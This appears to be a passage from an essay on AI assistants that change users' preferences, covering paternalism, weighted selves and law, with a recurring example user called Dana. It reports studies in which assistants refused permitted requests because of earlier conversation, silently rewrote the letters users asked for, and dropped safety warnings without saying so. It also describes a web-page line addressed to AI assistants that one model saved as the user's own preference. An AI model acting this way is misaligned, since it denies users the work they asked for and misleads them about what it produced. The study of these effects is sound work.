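Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes this objection to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for AI systems that steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. The system would have to classify each departure from that ideal as a mistake or a real preference. A person who eats sensibly all day and gives in to a snack at ten in the evening might have weak self-control, or she might value the pleasure more than the system assumes. If she accepts its corrections for years, she will come to want what it assumes she wants, and will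 feel that she has got to know herself better.

That last step is a prediction, and the evidence in the essay is mostly about skills. For example, school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. Losing practice at algebra is different from losing one's values. But the argument about who defines the ideal doesn't depend on the prediction and applies from the first day.

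### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard of their own that avoids choosing between a person's selves. A policy passes only if every evaluative state that she could reach scores it at least as high as inaction:

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | π₀] for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it could not improve for one version of the user without making it worse for another. The assistant may therefore influence her if no possible future version of her would object to that influence.

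In the example that suits this standard best, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. While undecided, Taylor would be glad of either career. After taking up one, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still rather have either than remain undecided. The assistant may encourage either choice, though the standard gives it no reason to favour one.

The standard requires every version of a user to agree, which is much rarer when the versions want opposite things. Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about conspiracy content, so the assistant must not intervene. The standard also counts versions that the assistant could produce only by manipulation, so the more ways an assistant has to corrupt a user, the less it is allowed to do to help. For example, if a very persuasive assistant could turn Alice into someone who despises healthy food, that Alice could veto a diet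 that every other Alice wants.

Unanimity doesn't always protect people, either. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes the unanimity test because every version of Charlie scores it at least as high as inaction. Yet Charlie's score for his own situation falls from −1 to −5, since he is now anxious and still missing his target. Each version judges only how much he drinks, not the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess, but the policy seems to leave Charlie worse off.

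For Dana in April, the five standards have these results.

| Standard | What the assistant should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Challenge her, as she asked in January | Her change of mind counts for nothing |
| Preferences without the assistant | Follow whatever she would have wanted by April on her own | Nobody knows what that is |
| No influence | Probably stay out of the subject | She gets neither comfort nor criticism |
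| Idealised preferences | Follow what a calm, fully informed Dana would want | Someone else has to work out what that is |
| Agreement of every version | Only what every reachable Dana prefers to having no assistant | Comfort mixed with honest comment might pass, but one version could veto it |

### "As judged by themselves"

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a simpler test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. A nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that this judgment is hypothetical and made from the person's standpoint after the nudge. The test is whether she would be glad of the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought.

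This approach keeps the person's values and corrects only her reasoning, so it is less intrusive than serving a wholly idealised self. But values and reasoning are hard to separate. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. Whether she would be glad of the increase may depend on how much she cares about her retired self. If she cares very little, we have to decide whether to correct that as an error in her reasoning or respect it as one of her values.

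The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself have pointed out a deeper problem, that a choice can change the preferences by which a person later judges it. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is sincerely glad, so the nudge passes the test, even though he has the aim it served only because he was nudged. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They think a separate measure of welfare might settle some of these cases.

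People might also regret whichever option they choose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same, and she would wish she had.

Dana might be happy either way. She is glad of the gentle answers, and we are supposing that if the assistant had kept challenging her, she would still have wanted to be challenged. Both courses could therefore pass. Giving her all the evidence, including how the assistant's training worked, might change her mind, but it would not restore the standards she had in January.

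The natural fix is to ask the user both before and after the change. In January, Dana would have rejected a slow drift towards comfort, so the gentle answers fail. Continued challenge passes, because she wanted it in January and would still have wanted it in April. This is the clearest result any of these tests gives for her, and the test is more lenient than unanimity because it consults only the versions of her that would actually have existed. But the result applies only to what the assistant should have done in the spring. If the assistant began challenging her again now, the Dana it would have to ask beforehand is the one who wants reassurance.

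### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew doesn't think that asking twice is enough. According to Carroll and colleagues, his own test also requires approval before and after, but from judgments that already give some weight to what the person values at other times. The idea comes from his theory of how people should make decisions that will change them, which he developed after years of wondering whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and averages their values:

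U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ.

Here Uᵢ is how much one self values an outcome, and αᵢ is the weight that self receives. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose January Dana values challenge at 10 and reassurance at 2, while April Dana values them at 4 and 9. If January Dana's preferences get a weight of 0.3 and April Dana's get 0.7, challenge scores 5.8 and reassurance 6.9, so the assistant should reassure her. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, challenge scores 6.4 and reassurance 6.2, so it should challenge her. This improves on giving either Dana a veto because it takes account of how much each wish matters to her. But it assumes that a 9 in April means as much as a 9 would have meant in January, and the result depends on the weights.

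Pettigrew thinks we may reasonably give more weight to selves who are more like our present self. That makes sense when a person is choosing for herself. For example, someone planning her old age may care more about a future self who shares her values than about one who has abandoned them. This weighting works badly when an assistant has caused the difference between the selves. The more its answers change Dana, the less she resembles her January self, and the less that self's objection counts. To prevent this, we would have to give less weight to selves that the assistant had improperly produced, which requires already knowing which influence was improper.

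Carroll and colleagues add that even reasonable weights may lead to inconsistent plans if a person chooses them again at each decision. Alice might give her future health enough weight on Monday to start a diet, but too little on Friday to continue it.

### Do the examples support the conclusion?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight objectives either leads to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples support the first half of this conclusion well. One result that we agree is bad is enough to show that an objective is not always right, and few people will want an assistant that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps Derek in a life he hates.

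The charge of excessive caution has less support in the examples. Carroll and colleagues judge five of them, and they rate neither the ban on influence nor the unanimous standard as clearly bad in any. Both standards leave Diana tired on the couch, and Carroll and colleagues consider this roughly acceptable. They rely more on the general point that people use tutoring and therapy systems in order to change. They are right about that. A man with severe depression, for example, may reject every suggestion of treatment, although he would be grateful for it once he recovered. Neither standard would let an assistant encourage him to get help.

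None of this rules out a ninth objective that does better. But Carroll and colleagues also argue that no rule using only scores and transitions, including any not yet proposed, can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, because the two cases are identical in the model. The argument is valid, but it matters only if an assistant should treat Bob and Diana differently, and Carroll and colleagues mark nudging Diana as hard to assess.

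It also applies only to rules that use nothing outside the model. One could object that a model is incomplete if it can't distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues reply that collecting everything relevant from real people would be very hard. That is probably true, but some of the missing information is fairly easy to get. Someone could ask Diana on a good day whether she wants the trainer to push her when she is tired, and check whether Bob keeps his new beliefs after learning why the system showed him that content. So the pessimistic conclusion is well supported for assistants that only add up a person's ratings, but not for assistants that also consider how the person's preferences changed.

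Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without any theory of whether to serve someone's earlier or later self. A friend of Alice's might talk her out of fast food tonight, but stop objecting if she still wanted to give up her diet a month later.

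## Rules an assistant could follow, and the charge of paternalism

Alice's friend can decide case by case when to stop objecting. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people has to train some general behaviour into it, and it can't know most of those people well. In a conversation, an assistant could:

- obey the present request;
- hold the user to limits she set earlier, with a way to lift them;
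- ask her what she wants to want;
- tell her openly when the way she uses it has changed;
- return value judgements to her instead of making them.

Developers could also judge answers by ratings that users give later, or after reflection, instead of straight away. This works only through training. Most of these options invite the complaint that the assistant is paternalistic.

### Soft and hard paternalism

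The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. A hard paternalist will stop a competent adult from harming himself even when his choice is fully voluntary. A soft paternalist interferes only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or just long enough to find out whether it is. In the usual illustration, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. An officer may hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he learns of the danger and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him back.

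Feinberg held that a choice can be more or less voluntary. Ignorance, pressure and intoxication make it less so, and he thought we should require a higher degree of voluntariness when the possible harm is serious or hard to undo. He imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, refusing him is soft paternalism. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, refusing him for his own good is hard paternalism.

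Feinberg was writing mainly about criminal law, and an assistant that declines to answer has far less power than the police, since Dana can ask someone else. His distinction is still useful because it draws attention to why the assistant is holding back. Dana's requests may not be fully voluntary, partly because she doesn't know that her assistant's training favoured comforting answers. A soft paternalist would tell her. If the assistant kept refusing her for her own good once she knew, that would be hard paternalism.

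Most people accept some hard paternalism, such as laws that make drivers wear seat belts. A company has less justification for it than a government, because users can't vote the company out and the company earns money from the choices it would be steering.

### Obeying the present request

Obedience is predictable, and it is never hard paternalism. It also lets people change their minds, which can be difficult with an assistant that has a long record of them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used earlier exchanges as a reason to resist a current request. In one report, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the different images the user had tried to make that day, noted that several attempts had already been "final", called this procrastination and refused to help.

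Yang then tested six models. Each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee. The executive then changed direction, for example by asking for an email offering the employee the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the requested document in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, and mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same requests without that conversation and fulfilled all 130, so the resistance came from the earlier conversation.

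About 36% of the documents that models did write for the executive contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and conciliatory language. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 36, they wrote an email announcing something else, such as a pause, and in 45 they withheld the email.

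In a further experiment, 360 people in an invented investment scenario told an assistant, whose responses Yang had scripted, to write a letter cancelling their investment. When the assistant complied, 88% of participants sent the letter, compared with 60% when it openly opposed the decision. The assistant gave another group a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the change, and 75% of them sent it. About a quarter of those senders said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Yet people in this group were no more likely than those with the compliant assistant to feel that it had questioned their decision. Participants stated their final intentions only after sending the letter, so it is unclear whether they had overlooked the change or accepted it.

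At a minimum, an assistant should not rewrite a user's request without telling her. If it does so for her own good, it overrides her choice without giving her a chance to insist on it.

A rule of obedience is weak because it protects a user's choices only after her wants have formed. An assistant could spend months making a user want reassurance, and supply it whenever she asked, without ever disobeying her.

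### Holding to earlier limits

Yang also describes a programmer who wanted to learn how to structure software and told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section of the program, the assistant kept to the earlier rule and declined, which delighted the programmer. Unlike the user who wanted another image prompt, the programmer had authorised the refusal.

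Like other forms of self-binding, a limit that a user asks the assistant to enforce is useful only if it holds when she is first tempted to break it. She must still be able to cancel it, or it doesn't respect her autonomy. A reasonable compromise is for the cancellation to take effect after a waiting period she chose in advance, such as a day. During that day the assistant is enforcing her own decision. Continuing to enforce the limit afterwards because it thought the limit was good for her would be hard paternalism.

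In practice, the assistant may lose the instruction. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explains that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process. The system then keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

Saved memory creates the opposite problem, because an assistant may apply an old wish to questions the user never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about topics such as health, money and safety, and changed only what each model remembered about the user. The table shows how often answers left out at least one critical item, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user.

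| Model | No saved preference | Saved note: "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the saved note, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to set up a generator out of the rain. The fumes can kill, so the user needs to know to keep it outdoors and well away from doors and windows. With the saved note, Gemini included the safe distance in a 23-word answer, so it could be brief without dropping the warning. In another version, Gemini had summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and had saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. Its whole answer was "Under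 an eave or awning." Planted preferences like this made 93% of Gemini's answers incomplete, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ignored them.

Cahyono did not show that such omissions harm anyone. When another model played the user and described its next steps, those plans were about equally safe in nearly every condition, perhaps because it already had the information the answers left out. Models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer. Still, a user who asks for short answers has not asked to go without a warning about carbon monoxide, so an assistant that omits it is not deferring to a want she expressed.

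Cahyono tried two remedies for users who asked the model to keep it simple and whose saved profiles described them as anxious and fond of short answers. The first was an instruction to include anything that could change the decision and to say when details were missing. This cut silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but the answers still left out most of the missing information. The second had the model list what the user needed to know before taking her profile into account, then write a simple answer around that list. Gemini's share of incomplete answers fell from 68% to 58% with the instruction and to 44% with the list. With Dana, an assistant could likewise decide what was true and important about her quarrel before considering how gently she wanted to hear it.

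### Asking, and pointing out a change

Asking a user what she wants to want is at most soft paternalism, because she can answer however she likes. But a question can also change what people do. In one version of Yang's investment experiment, the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead. Only 61% of them sent their cancellation letter, about the same as when the assistant openly opposed them.

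Some of that drop may have been a benefit, if people who never sent the letter were glad of the pause. Even with the compliant assistant, 43% of participants ended up saying they would rather suspend the investment, so many had not been firmly committed to cancelling it. Yang recommends that assistants interrupt people like this only when the stakes justify it, which fits Feinberg's view that serious choices need to be more voluntary than trivial ones. An assistant might reasonably ask Dana once whether she wants comfort or a frank opinion about her relationship, but it would have no good reason to ask which desires she wants to have before giving her a recipe.

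An assistant can tell a user that her behavior has changed without asking her anything. It might mention that she used to ask for criticism and now asks only for comfort, or that she used to write once a week and now writes every night. People often miss gradual changes in themselves, and hearing about one leaves her free to continue as she is.

Remarks about a user's habits easily turn into diagnoses. In one of Yang's reports, an assistant refusing a technical request brought up the user's unrelated earlier comment about sleeping badly. It kept treating the comment as relevant after the user asked it to proceed. A better rule would have the assistant mention a change in the user's habits once, without speculating about their character, and then do what the user asked.

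### Returning value judgements

Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, even if it means well. In some of the conversations they studied, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about a relationship without helping them work out what they valued.

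Saved preferences can make an assistant more likely to decide for people. Twenty of Cahyono's scenarios involved choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when no preference was saved. When a preference for short answers was saved, Gemini left out the explanation and picked an option in 38% of its answers, and DeepSeek in 33%.

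Someone who asks for an opinion usually wants one. Suppose Dana asks whether she was unfair to her partner, and the assistant replies only with questions because it thinks she would be better off working it out alone. The assistant is withholding its opinion from a competent adult for her own good, which is a mild form of hard paternalism. Holding back would be easier to justify if the assistant had heard only one side of the quarrel and told Dana it couldn't tell whether she had been unfair.

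A sensible version of the rule would have the assistant explain what the answer depends on and ask Dana about anything it doesn't know. If she still wanted an opinion, it would give one and call it an opinion. Adding "it's up to you" to a confident verdict would satisfy the rule only in form.

### What has to change in training

A rule for conversations works only if training leads the assistant to follow it. More careful wording in Dana's January request would not have changed what training rewarded. A preference model can do little to discourage disempowering answers, as happened in the test by Sharma and colleagues.

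Delayed ratings would change the reward used in training. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture only short-term preferences. If users rated advice a week later, training could penalise a message that they regretted sending, even if it had seemed perfect at first. But many users would never reply, and the ratings would also reflect other things that happened that week.

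Delay alone would not help with Dana, who would still approve of the gentler answers in June. The company could partly solve this problem by asking her whether the assistant has done what she asked for in January, instead of whether she is happy with the answers. She could truthfully say that it hasn't, even if she no longer minds.

Delayed ratings withhold nothing from anyone, so they are not paternalistic in a conversation. But they give more weight to some of a person's judgements than to others. If developers kept only the reflective judgements they agreed with, that would be paternalism in training, where no user could see it.

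Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, instead proposes that models learn each person's preferences separately. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will serve the minority badly. A personalized model might have kept challenging Dana even if most users wanted comfort.

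However, the proposed system would keep learning from people's ratings, corrections and engagement, while trying to separate lasting preferences from noise. Dana has wanted reassurance for months, so the system would probably treat this as a lasting preference and reinforce it. It would also reward the assistant for changing users, as other training on their approval does. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of lock-in and manipulation, and suggests managing them with safety limits that apply to everyone.

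### The reply that no option is neutral

A company might say it is pointless to look for a rule that leaves users as they are. If the assistant comforts Dana, it strengthens her habit. If it refuses, she may feel rebuked or go elsewhere. If it asks what she wants, it makes her think about something she hadn't been thinking about. Since all three responses shape her, the company might conclude that none respects her autonomy more than the others.

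The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A supermarket has to put something at a small child's eye level, but that doesn't make sweets as good a choice as anything else. Influences differ in whether a person can inspect them, learn how they work and undo them, and these are three of the signs that an influence is acceptable. In Yang's experiment, people whose assistant openly opposed them could tell that it was trying to change their minds, and every letter they sent said what they had asked for. The altered letter gave people no visible objection to consider or reject.

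If anything, the lack of a neutral option makes the company more responsible. If it trains its assistant to give the answers that get the most approval, it can't claim to be leaving people alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell and colleagues think Claude should hold people's attention only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" does. People don't return to such friends out of compulsion, they write. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, but think the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

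They also try to avoid imposing one idea of a good life by asking Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful. This leaves a lot to Claude's judgement, which allows for unforeseen cases but makes compliance hard to check. What Dana would endorse on reflection is also least reliable as a guide when the assistant may have affected her reflection.

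OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI aims to "maximize users' autonomy" and prefers to make as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". When two instructions of equal authority conflict, the model should follow the later one, so Dana's request for reassurance cancels her January request.

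Users can override the weakest instructions without saying so, through context or their history. This is convenient for matters of style, but a model can infer too much from a remark. Cahyono had simulated users mention in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, it saved the remark in its notes about the user in 78% to 100% of cases, and the remark could affect later answers on other subjects.

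OpenAI has also made commitments about dependence. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it will optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for unhelpful time spent on its products. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers and how models should handle false premises. The summary of that revision mentions no change to how adults' later instructions replace earlier ones.

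Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec in 596 short conversations, with another model grading the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. They gave no separate score for dependence, and short conversations could not reveal a change that takes months.

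Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and promises to be open about the differences. Yang's results suggest one such difference. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns about a request and then respect the user's wishes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually withheld the executive's document. Some hesitation was reasonable, since the executive gave no reason for the change and an employee's job depended on it. But concern for the employee can't fully explain the result, because Claude was at least as likely to withhold an email offering the job back.

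### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending the harm. Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

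Dana's assistant probably falls outside Article 5. Nobody designed its gentleness to manipulate her, and becoming more forgiving of a partner may not count as significant harm. A company would have a weaker defense if it found that its training was making users dependent and kept the training for the revenue. Even then, a court would have to decide whether comforting answers are a manipulative technique.

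In the United States, two of the earliest state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

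California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part.

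Both laws define companion chatbots in ways that exclude some business tools, and they may not clearly cover a general assistant. Even if they applied to Dana's assistant, they would do little for her. She knows she is talking to a machine, and her conversations last a few minutes. Neither law restricts training on approval or forbids a company to flatter an adult.

### Dana's next conversation

Dana tells the assistant that her partner has cancelled a weekend away for the second time. She asks it to tell her she is overreacting and to write her partner a message saying she doesn't mind.

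If the assistant's rule is to obey the present request, it writes Dana's message without slipping in a complaint on her behalf. It can't honestly tell her that she is overreacting, because it doesn't know why her partner cancelled, but it can say that there may be a good reason. Dana sends the message and feels better. The assistant has respected her authority over her own relationship, but it hasn't reminded her that in January she asked it to point out this kind of excuse.

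If the rule is to say openly when a pattern has changed, the assistant still writes the message first, so that Dana doesn't have to sit through a lecture to get it. It then mentions what she asked for in January, and says that its answers have grown gentler since and that its training tends to favour answers people find comforting. It offers to answer the earlier way for a few weeks if she would like to compare. The assistant needs access to the January conversations to do this, and the company has to have told it about the training, since it could not learn that from talking to Dana.

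This is at most soft paternalism, because the assistant gives her information that bears on her choice and withholds nothing. The assistant's remark may irritate her, or lead her to put off sending the message and think about it overnight, but she would know what had caused this and could disagree. If she replies that she would rather keep things as they are, the assistant should accept that and not raise the matter again the next time her partner cancels.
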